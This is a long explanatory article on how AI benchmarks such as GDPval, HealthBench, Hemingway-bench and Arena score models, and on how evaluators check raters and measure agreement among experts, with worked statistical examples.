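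OpenAI's September 2026 table of results for GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score, but the company's economists still use the benchmark. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links gains on GDPval to growth in business use of the company's models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the correlation between GPT-5.6's improvement on the relevant tasks and the growth in use was 0.34 across 19 kinds of department. Squaring that correlation shows that the improvement accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong roughly 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that expert rankings predict what people find useful.

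The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks under its own scoring system, GDPval-AA. In June 2026, it ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, with a score of 1890. That score is on a different scale from OpenAI's percentages, so it can't be used to measure how much models have improved since GPT-5.2. By October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed GDPval-AA among its additional tests, outside the firm's main index.

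Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to pick fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, since much ordinary work will never justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, drops government and real estate and adds fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. It suits someone deciding where an expensive model is worth buying, while GDPval suits someone who wants to know how much of today's paid work a model could do. The choice of occupations also affects the overall score, because in 2025 the strongest models were close to the professionals in some occupations and far behind in others.

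Mercor, the human-data company, runs similar but narrower tests. Its professionals help build APEX-Agents, in which models use Google's office software to complete hours-long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. In late September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* put Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly five points either way.

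### HealthBench: points for each thing a physician wants

One missing sentence in a medical answer can matter more than everything else in it, and HealthBench lets physicians write scoring criteria that reflect this. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who practise in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and about 48,000 criteria in total, or nearly ten per conversation. Some conversations test whether a model recognises an emergency, and others test whether it asks for missing details, expresses uncertainty or adapts its advice to a country with few hospitals.

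Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score for an answer is:

score = all points received, including negative ones ÷ all positive points available

A result below zero counts as zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) work through several cases in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* using Dr. Info, a medical assistant that their own company makes. In one, a clinician doesn't know what to do for a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling and whose joint keeps bleeding after treatment with clotting factor. The third column below shows how Dr. Info's answer scored, and the last shows how it would have scored if it had opened by telling the clinician to call the emergency team.

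| Criterion | Points | Actual answer | With the call for help first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 25 | | −3 | 17 |
| Score | | 0 | 0.68 |

A single sentence raises the answer's score from 0 to 0.68. At the end of the answer, the same sentence would have avoided the penalty but missed the ten points, for a score of 7 out of 25, or 0.28. Putting the call for help first, as the physician thought necessary, therefore adds 0.40 to the score on this question.

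The weights are matters of judgment, but they also vary. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' cases, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and losing oxygen, and Dr. Info again failed to send the user for emergency help. This rubric offered five points for doing so and no penalty for leaving it out, and the answer scored 0.5 because it earned the other five points available. On the earlier rubric, the same omission, with a patient in similar danger, lost all the credit. Averaging over thousands of conversations evens out such differences when comparing models, but a single score of 0.5 does not mean that half the answer was safe to act on.

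OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to check which criteria an answer met. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the questions. In tests on models from September 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, but scored lowest when working unaided. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians.

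"Outscored" here means that the models' answers covered more of what other physicians had listed. A physician writing to a patient may mention only the two points that matter, which can be good practice but misses most of a ten-item list. This scoring favors a model that mentions everything plausible, unless the physician who wrote the list also deducted points for excess.

### HealthBench Professional

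OpenAI dealt with part of this in a second version for clinicians' own work, covering consultations, documentation and medical research (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). Answers now lose about 1.5 points, on a 100-point scale, for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. OpenAI also now reports negative scores instead of rounding them up to zero, so the haemophilia answer would count as −12.

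The test is hard by design. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make a model fail, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. A score of 60 therefore does not measure how often a model would help a doctor on an ordinary day.

Physicians in the matching specialty answered every question, with web access and no time limit, and scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that OpenAI launched alongside the benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports. The same model scored 48.1 by itself, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects results. The model alone accounts for 4.4 points of the 15.3-point lead over physicians, and the product adds the rest.

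In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 63.4% for the model of that name, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. The lead over Fable 5 is 2.5 points. The length rule deducts that much for about 850 characters, or one long paragraph, so a slightly different length penalty could change which company comes first.

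When anyone can run a benchmark's grading criteria, developers can also tune their systems to them. Wizwand's page shows a specialised system called MDIA rising from 52.2 to 62.7 between two versions, both from May 2026. Its developers may have made it a much better medical assistant, and they may also have learned what the rubrics reward, but the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

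### Hemingway-bench: which one is better written?

Surge AI argues against checklists using the example of a request for an eight-line poem about the moon. A simple evaluation would check whether the answer is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon, but a dull poem could pass all three checks. Surge wants to reward what readers value in a poem, such as surprise, rhythm and emotional weight, and doubts that any list can capture these qualities.

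It therefore leaves the decision to professional writers, including screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors who already work on its platform. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons. The requests include bedtime stories, emails to landlords and imitations of 1950s Beat poetry. For each pair, a judge gives an overall verdict and eight separate ratings: implicit intent, creativity, writing quality, truthfulness, coherence, instruction following, verbosity and humour. Implicit intent means whether the text serves a purpose the user did not state. The overall verdict is a separate judgment, so a judge can prefer a text that broke an instruction.

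One request on Surge's leaderboard shows how a judge can strongly prefer one of two responses that meet the same requirements. The user wants a quiet story in which a man who dislikes cats helps his elderly neighbour look for hers and gradually suspects that she doesn't have one. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both wrote stories with the reluctant man, the search, the missing food bowls and a kind lie at the end, and a checklist made from the request would pass both. The judge strongly preferred Claude's, in which the two keep going for walks long after the cat has stopped being the reason, and called Gemini's cold and full of stock details.

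Elsewhere the judges' reasons combine taste with faults that a rubric could have caught. A user asked for a short story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used four metaphors in its first five sentences, which the judge found "excessive to the point of parody". The judge also objected that the story continues until the narrator has a law degree and an ex-wife. Any rubric for this story could include a check that it stays within the period the user asked for.

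A more detailed checklist would not solve the problem of the metaphors. A rule that deducted points for every image after the second would also penalize a comic horror story that won a comparison for Kimi K2.5, a later model in the same family. That story, whose last line is "The milk tastes like applause," is as full of images as the one that lost, but the judge thought they worked in a tale about a man who suspects his life is a television trick. A criterion such as "the images suit the story" would allow for this, but whoever applied it would have to rely on their own taste.

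### The ranking, and what it leaves out

When Surge first published results, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 held the top three places. By 10 August 2026 the leaderboard had 35 entries, and Gemini 3 Flash had fallen to ninth, Gemini 3 Pro to eighth and Claude Opus 4.5 to seventeenth.

| Place | Model | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1118 | 1097–1139 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1075 | 1053–1097 |
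| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1069 | 1053–1085 |
| 4 | Kimi K3 | 1066 | 1044–1088 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1066 | 1048–1084 |
| 6 | GPT 5.6 Sol | 1061 | 1040–1082 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5 | 1055 | 1032–1079 |
| 35 | Nova 2 Pro | 754 | 724–784 |

If the ranges are 95% intervals, Fable 5 is clearly ahead, but the next eight models are too close to rank. If the points follow the Elo scale used in chess, Fable 5's 43-point lead over Gemini 3.6 Flash means that judges would prefer it about 56% of the time, and they would prefer it to Nova 2 Pro about 89% of the time.

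Like any ranking built on pairwise comparisons, the table doesn't show whether any of the models writes well. That may be tolerable in creative writing, where a user can read the story and decide, but it would be much worse in medicine. If two models both left out the call for help in the haemophilia case, neither would earn HealthBench's points for it, whereas a pairwise comparison would still reward the one with the clearer paragraph on fluids. GDPval falls somewhere in between. It uses a professional's work as the standard, so a shared omission counts against the models only if the professional avoided it and the grader noticed.

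Judgments of taste are also hard for others to reuse. A developer whose model fails a HealthBench criterion knows what to fix, and another laboratory can apply the same criterion next year, whereas a developer who loses on Hemingway-bench gets an explanation that applies to only one story. Someone also revised at least one published version of these explanations, because the judge of the comic horror story calls the writing "quite creative and original" on one of Surge's pages, while the same passage on another page has "brilliant".

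Surge picked its judges partly by how they had scored on its own platform over hundreds of earlier tasks in writing and evaluating writing. Their professional experience is a good reason to trust them on pacing or tone. But if people earned high scores by agreeing with the platform's other reviewers, the panel will share that group's tastes, such as a preference for restraint over ornament.

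## How is the quality of the raters checked, and why do qualified experts disagree?

Surge chooses judges by their earlier scores, which is one of several ways to check raters. An evaluator may also look at credentials, set an entry test, mix questions with known answers into the work, give the same task to several people, have reviewers go over the ratings, and audit a sample at the end. These checks catch people who are unqualified, careless or dishonest. They do much less to reduce disagreement among qualified, careful and honest raters, which is common even among specialists in the same field.

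### From credentials to audit

Credentials show that someone has studied or practised a subject, but not that the person will read carefully. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-processing papers describe their raters, classifies a study as having no quality control if it hired experts and simply trusted their judgments.

An evaluator may also fail to check the credentials it asks for. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, describes internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme in which subject specialists were supposed to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and AI-generated text. A former manager who reviewed contractors' work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified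 the degrees. Scale disputes the story and says its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents concern training data and stop a month before Scale launched the SEAL leaderboards, so they are not evidence about the leaderboards' raters, but they are a reason to want more detail than Scale gives about how it screened its coding raters.

An entry test screens out people whose knowledge is out of date or who can't apply the evaluator's instructions. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, candidates sat an exam in their own field, and a senior specialist then reviewed their work on a trial task that used the real instructions. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicts between values, required 85 out of 100 on a closed-book exam. Candidates then labelled 50 examples and had to reach a kappa of 0.75 against the organisers' answers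 (kappa is an agreement statistic, explained below). Some evaluators also train people between attempts. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (2026), Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues had seven clinical trainees score the same sample of answers to people seeking counselling, held a workshop on their disagreements, and tested them again. The reviewers they kept matched the answers of three senior experts 78.8% of the time.

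Questions with known answers catch people who stop paying attention after they pass the test. The simplest kind is an attention check, which tells the rater which option to select. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three attention checks in every batch of 30 posts and discarded a rater's work on any batch where they failed two. A gold question looks like ordinary work but has an answer that experts settled beforehand. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of political comments from Bangladesh, 2% of the items were gold questions, and the organisers paused and retrained anyone whose agreement fell too low.

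At that rate, a rater who labels 500 items sees ten gold questions. A rater who is wrong a fifth of the time still has about a 38% chance of getting at least nine right, so ten questions are enough to catch someone who is guessing but barely distinguish a good rater from a mediocre one. Gold questions are also hard to write for work such as Surge's story comparisons, unless one of the two stories is plainly bad.

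A rater who pastes each task into a chatbot will pass most attention checks. If the task is to compare language models, the evaluation is then done by an AI, which may be one of the models being compared. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged raters who selected and copied the text. Comparing raters' answers can also expose people who cheat in simple ways, according to *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), but catching those who cheat selectively may take many questions with known answers. In online research generally, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found few AI-assisted submissions, though researchers routinely approved them.

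Giving several people the same task reveals anyone whose answers differ from everyone else's. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had eight online workers label each Reddit post as for Brexit, against it or neither. Every worker had a 98% approval rate on the platform and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Agreement was still well below what the researchers expected, and they found that several of the busiest workers were not reading the posts. They then removed anyone who matched the majority less than 25% of the time. But a worker who picked one of the three labels at random would match it about 33% of the time, so this rule mostly catches people who keep choosing an unpopular label. A higher cut-off would catch more guessers, but also some careful readers who hold a minority view. Scale AI has wrongly removed workers, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025),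 which describes company lists that marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and some as "mistakenly banned".

Reviewers can catch errors in a single rating, such as a "no" without a reason or a coding answer that the rater never ran. Scale's retired boards had two layers of such reviewers. But if reviewers change ratings, any agreement measured afterwards partly reflects their changes. Suppose two raters agree on 78 of 100 tasks and a reviewer settles half of the remaining 22. Agreement is now 89%, but the raters are no more reliable than before. *Thomson* (2026) therefore advises having expert raters work independently before any discussion and reconciling only selected items afterwards. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* kept both original labels alongside the final one, so anyone with the records can still calculate the original agreement. Scale AI gives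 no agreement figure for either board, before or after review, although three ratings per task would have been enough to calculate one.

The last check is an audit, which at Scale covered a random 10% of finished tasks. If a rater rushed 30 tasks, there is a 96% chance that the audit included at least one of them. If the rater rushed only three, the chance is 27%. An audit of this size can find a bad rater or estimate the overall error rate, but it leaves most individual errors in place. Auditors who work for the company that ran the evaluation may also share its idea of a good answer.

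### Four ways to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgment. To test HealthBench's AI grader, OpenAI had physicians mark whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so percent agreement was 77.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues report a somewhat lower figure, 71%, for GDPval's graders.

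Much of this agreement would happen by chance. Two physicians who never read the answers but each gave a pass 77% of the time at random would both pass 0.77 × 0.77, or 59%, of cases and both fail 0.23 × 0.23, or 5%. They would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For HealthBench, kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the physicians achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. The figure is approximate because Cohen's version uses each rater's own pass rate, and because about 6% of the cases had more than two raters, where a single dissent counts as a split.

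Kappa depends heavily on how often raters choose each option. If the physicians had passed half of the answers, the same 77.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.55. If models improved until 95% of answers passed, physicians who agreed on 92% of cases would have a kappa of only 0.16. A falling kappa can therefore mean models have improved and few failures are left to agree on.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

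alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On the HealthBench figures, alpha is 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36 again. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which 4 versus 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.80 as good and 0.67 as the minimum for drawing conclusions.

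Alpha can also be negative. Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. They always differ, while two scores drawn at random from all the scores would differ only half the time. Their disagreement is therefore twice what chance would produce, and alpha is 1 − 2, or −1. Something similar happened in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists scored 360 answers from four language models on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. Alpha was −0.203 for one of these qualities, whether an answer made clear the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4. These scores show that one psychiatrist was much stricter than the other, which is different from preferring the answers that the other disliked.

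The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between raters + remaining variation)

All three psychiatrists scored every answer, so Jafari and colleagues could separate a rater's strictness from random error. That isn't possible when each answer has its own random set of raters, as in *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of judgments about meaning. Jafari and colleagues used a version of the ICC that counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Across all eight qualities, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269, which means that about 27% of the variation in scores came from the answers and the rest came from the raters and from error. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and anything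 higher is excellent. Kappa, alpha and the ICC are nearly the same for large numbers of yes-or-no judgments, so HealthBench's 0.36 would also count as poor.

### What averaging buys

An unreliable rater can still be useful as part of a panel, because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

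With r = 0.36 and three raters, this is 1.08 / 1.72, or about 0.63. With nine raters it is 3.24 / 3.88, or about 0.84.

| Judgment | One rater | Three raters | Nine raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians on HealthBench criteria | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Psychiatrists, all eight qualities | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Psychiatrists, limits of AI only | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

*PainterBench* (2026), a test in which models make drawings, rearranges the formula to find how many raters an evaluator needs. A reliability of 0.75 requires 3 × (1 − r) / r raters, rounded up. That is six physicians or nine psychiatrists, and 32 psychiatrists for the limits of AI. A reliability of 0.90 would take 16 physicians. HealthBench usually had two per case. Adding raters soon becomes expensive when the test covers professional work. With nine graders instead of three, GDPval would take about three years of work per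 model.

The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Averaging can't remove a bias that they share, just as extra ratings couldn't on Scale's boards. Each rater's habits also affect every item that the rater scores. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments.

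A leaderboard doesn't need each rating to be as reliable as this may suggest, because it averages over many tasks and raters, but averaging helps less when two models are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that many comparisons with a fairly large number of judgments would have needed far more to reliably detect the differences in question.

Averages can also mislead people who compare AI graders with experts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored how models responded to people in distress. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it reframed the situation and 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user said. The AI graders' kappa with the average of the two experts was between 0.63 and 0.72 on all three, so on endorsement they seemed to agree with the experts better than the experts agreed with each other. But an average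 is easier to match because it contains less individual error than either expert's own scores. It still contains some error, which limits how well any grader can match it. By a formula that *SCRIBE* uses, even a grader that gave every answer its true score would correlate with the average of three HealthBench physicians at only about 0.79, the square root of 0.63.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagree on HealthBench. They used 60,896 pass-or-fail judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where each case is one answer checked against one criterion. They divided the variation in these judgments into a part that depends on the physician, a part that depends on the criterion, and a residual.

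Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation. This share would be much larger if some physicians were strict about everything and others lenient. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual records lowered the rate of splits by just 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also seemed to disagree no less on cases in their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess specialties from the cases each physician received, so they could have missed an effect. Stricter screening would therefore do little for a panel like this one, but OpenAI had already selected these physicians, so the results don't show that screening is unnecessary.

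The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. It explained much less about whether physicians would disagree, between 3.6% and 6.9% depending on the method.

That leaves a residual of 81.8%, which Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as noise from physicians reacting differently to particular cases or one physician judging inconsistently from day to day. This overstates the disagreement, because their model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If one answer tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians may agree that the first passes and the second fails, but the difference between the two answers still goes into the residual.

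The split rate can be used to estimate how much of the residual is disagreement. The variance between two ratings of the same case is half their average squared difference. For marks of 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 when the physicians split and 0 otherwise, so the variance within cases is about 0.225 / 2, or 0.1125. Disagreement of all kinds therefore accounts for about 62% of the total variance of 0.1807. Subtracting the 2.4 points for generally strict or lenient physicians leaves about 60 points for disagreement over particular cases. This is still by far the largest part of the variation, but it is about three fifths of the total, while the whole residual is about four fifths. The other 22 points or so of the residual are real differences between answers. Added to the 15.8 points for the criterion, they come to 38% of the variation on which physicians agree, which is close to the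 kappa of 0.36.

Part of that disagreement comes from missing information. In 8,526 of the cases, physicians had already classified the user's question in a separate group decision. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, so missing information raised the odds of a split about 2.55-fold. Where the question was clear but medicine had no settled answer, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

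Suppose, for example, that a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child and doesn't mention the child's weight. One physician imagines a typical ten-year-old and passes an answer with a normal dose, while another thinks of a toddler and fails it. If the parent instead asks about a treatment on which the research is divided, both physicians know this and can agree that a good answer should say so.

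Borgohain and Mariathas point out that these categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that most of it would remain even with better questions. The practical effect could be larger than one would expect from that figure. If the 3,420 cases with missing information had split at the same rate as the clear ones, there would have been about 506 fewer splits out of 1,636, a reduction of 31%. This assumes that the missing information caused the extra splits, though unclear questions may differ from clear ones in other ways. Even so, adding missing details to a question, such as a child's weight, is far cheaper than hiring more physicians.

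No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, but it could be considerable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline cell changes repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. An evaluator can measure this inconsistency by giving raters a few of their old tasks again, and should do so before treating a split between two raters as a difference of opinion.

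### When experts hold different standards

The three psychiatrists differed more consistently than the HealthBench physicians. The most generous gave a higher score than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%, even after a 90-minute session in which they practised with the scales and discussed their differences. One likely reason is that each psychiatrist had to decide what a 4 out of 5 for "empathy" meant, while the HealthBench physicians judged specific criteria, such as whether an answer sends the user to emergency care.

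Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and found that each had a coherent idea of a good answer. One first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly content if it could not. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not seek help again. The strictest gave high marks for stating the limits of AI only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The most generous was satisfied on this point if an answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

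The disagreement was among the largest on answers about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where a consistent standard matters most. It was smallest on answers about ADHD, but only 0.14 points smaller than on answers about suicide, on a five-point scale.

If the same three people score every model, a consistently harsh rater lowers all the scores equally, so the ranking need not change. Differences in what raters value do affect the ranking, because models differ in those respects too. A panel of psychiatrists who all shared the strictest one's views would favour whichever model most often says it is an AI. With a mixed panel, the average falls between the raters' standards, and Jafari and colleagues object that it then matches no psychiatrist's judgment.

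Their own example suggests that some of this disagreement could be reduced, although they regard it as irreducible. An evaluator could replace "limits of AI" with two yes-or-no questions, whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it refers the user to a professional. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both almost every time. In another field, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had people and language models classify political texts under the same written rules, and clarifying a vague set of rules raised agreement substantially. The researchers had kept the human raters from discussing difficult cases, so the improvement came from the rules and not from a private understanding among them.

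But the psychiatrists would still disagree about how many points each of the two questions is worth. Whoever writes the rubric would decide that, and the published agreement would be high because the raters no longer had a say in the points. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics already disagree about how many points a response should lose for a missing call for help.

### What agreement says about raters, criteria and tasks

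Low agreement alone doesn't show that raters are bad. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025), five people rated answers from five models about the annual reports of seven large technology companies. They scored relevance, completeness, clarity, conciseness and factual accuracy from 1 to 5. Alpha ranged from −0.071 to 0.125 and the ICC from −0.079 to 0.119. The scores varied more from rater to rater than from answer to answer.

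Mohsin's low agreement figures don't show that financial experts disagree about AI, because the five raters, whom the results section calls experts, had backgrounds in engineering and language processing and were not financial analysts. The answers may also have been too similar to tell apart. The models' average scores all fell between 3.92 and 4.08, and Mohsin calculated agreement separately for each model, so any difference between a good model and a bad one could not count towards it. Suppose the variance from raters and error is 0.45. If the variance between answers is 0.05, the ICC is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10. If the same raters, working with the same care, receive a mixture of excellent and terrible answers with a variance of 0.45, the ICC is 0.50. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the raters, though they are good evidence that these ratings can't support a ranking of the five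 models.

The same effect appears when evaluators compare models. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that people agreed more when the systems they compared were very different, and that agreement did not improve when only the best systems remained. Raters are therefore least likely to agree about the models at the top of a leaderboard, which readers look at most closely.

High agreement may only mean that the question was easy. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, undergraduates checked whether questions were scientifically sound and realistic, with a kappa of 0.82. People with teaching expertise then judged the risks in how a tutor might respond, with a kappa of 0.74. The students had a more factual question to answer, so their higher agreement doesn't show that they were better judges.

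An evaluator whose raters often disagree can find out which explanation applies. If raters contradict their own earlier marks, they are being careless or the task is unclear. If they repeat their own marks but differ from one another, they are probably applying different standards, and talking to each of them may show where the criterion needs splitting. If agreement rises sharply when the evaluator adds a few deliberately bad answers to the batch, the original answers were too similar.

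Errors are harder to notice when raters agree, because raters who trained together can make the same mistakes. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested this with 2,560 messages that teachers had written to an AI assistant. Three people and five language models labelled each message using a list of 72 teaching topics. Agreement between two raters was the number of labels they shared, divided by the number of different labels they used between them. For example, "grading, feedback" and "grading, lesson planning" share one label out of three and score 0.33. Pairs of people averaged 0.52, while pairs of one person and one model averaged 0.30. Under the usual assumption that higher agreement means better work, the models did worse than the people.

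Liu and colleagues then showed 855 pairs of label lists to another education researcher, who did not know who or what had produced them. In 555 of the pairs, one list came from a person and the other from a model. The researcher had a clear preference in 515 of these, choosing the person's labels 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%), a difference well within chance. Results varied widely between models. When the researcher had a clear preference, she or he chose Claude Opus 4.8's labels over a person's 58.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 37.3% of the time.

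On some topics, the human labellers agreed with one another but the researcher still sided with the models. The labellers had practised together for three rounds and had apparently learned to use certain labels sparingly. The researcher endorsed the label for English language skills 61% of the time when only a model had applied it, and 30% of the time when only a person had. On other labels, the researcher strongly favoured the people. For teaching materials adapted to different levels, for example, the researcher endorsed 86% of the disputed uses by people and 27% of those by models. These percentages are rough, because a typical label had only about 18 disputed uses.

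The study used one judge, and a different one might have preferred the sparing use of labels. It also examined the labelling of messages, not the scoring of models' answers. It does show that a group can agree with one another and still lose to an outsider's judgment, which none of the agreement statistics would reveal. Entry tests can produce such a group even if its members have never practised together. If an evaluator admits only people who match its gold answers, and some of those answers are wrong, the experts who would have noticed the errors are most likely to fail the test.

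## Do experts judge better than ordinary users or AI graders?

Expert raters are expensive and often disagree, so an evaluator needs a reason to prefer them to ordinary users, who vote for free, or to AI graders, which cost little. Most of the evidence on users comes from the voting site Arena. Experts catch errors that users miss, but a ranking can stay accurate despite many bad votes if those votes don't consistently favour particular models.

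### How often users agree with experts

In a 2024 paper, LMSYS, which then ran the site, compared past votes with expert judgments. It randomly sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, checked facts with a search engine, and took three to five minutes per comparison. LMSYS also had GPT-4 judge the same answers.

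| Who agreed with whom | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | 72.8% (75%) | 73.8% (67%) |
| Users and expert 2 | 77.8% (73%) | 83.1% (71%) |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% (79%) | 79.4% (76%) |
| GPT-4 and expert 1 | 81.0% (73%) | 76.3% (69%) |
| GPT-4 and expert 2 | 78.5% (71%) | 79.3% (73%) |

The figures in brackets are the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge chose GPT-4 Turbo and assuming no ties. They are high because every judge chose GPT-4 Turbo in at least three quarters of the comparisons.

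LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. The evidence for individual votes is weaker than it appears from the percentages. In the Llama comparisons, users agreed with the first expert slightly less often than expected by chance, while the two experts agreed with each other well above chance. In the GPT-3.5 comparisons, users agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. With 160 comparisons, most of these rates have a margin of error of six or seven points. Overall, however, users and experts agreed completely on which model was better.

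LMSYS attributes most of the gap between users and experts to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But the experts were graduate students who did not specialize in whatever the users had asked about, so their advantage may have come from spending a few minutes with a search engine. Ordinary users who did the same might have judged as well.

### Surge's 500 votes

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, a user preferred an answer that said Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly said she speaks it when she arrives in Oz. In the other example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

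Surge argues that voters skim for two seconds and choose whatever looks impressive, so developers can climb the ranking with long answers, bold headings and emojis. Surge gives no source for the two-second figure. But its main complaint is that users miss factual errors, and LMSYS had already said this about its own voters.

LMSYS's agreement rates of 73% to 83% and Surge's 48% could both be correct, because the two groups may have examined very different votes. LMSYS chose pairs of models with a clear favourite, and raters agree most when the models differ most in quality. Surge does not say how it chose its votes, and a sample of close contests between leading models would produce much more disagreement.

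Whether experts judge better also depends on the type of request. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers to 30 requests on each of several topics, and GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of requests about programming games in Python but only 53% of requests about films. An expert who reviewed votes on film recommendations would often disagree with the user without either being wrong. An outside expert also has to guess what the user wanted.

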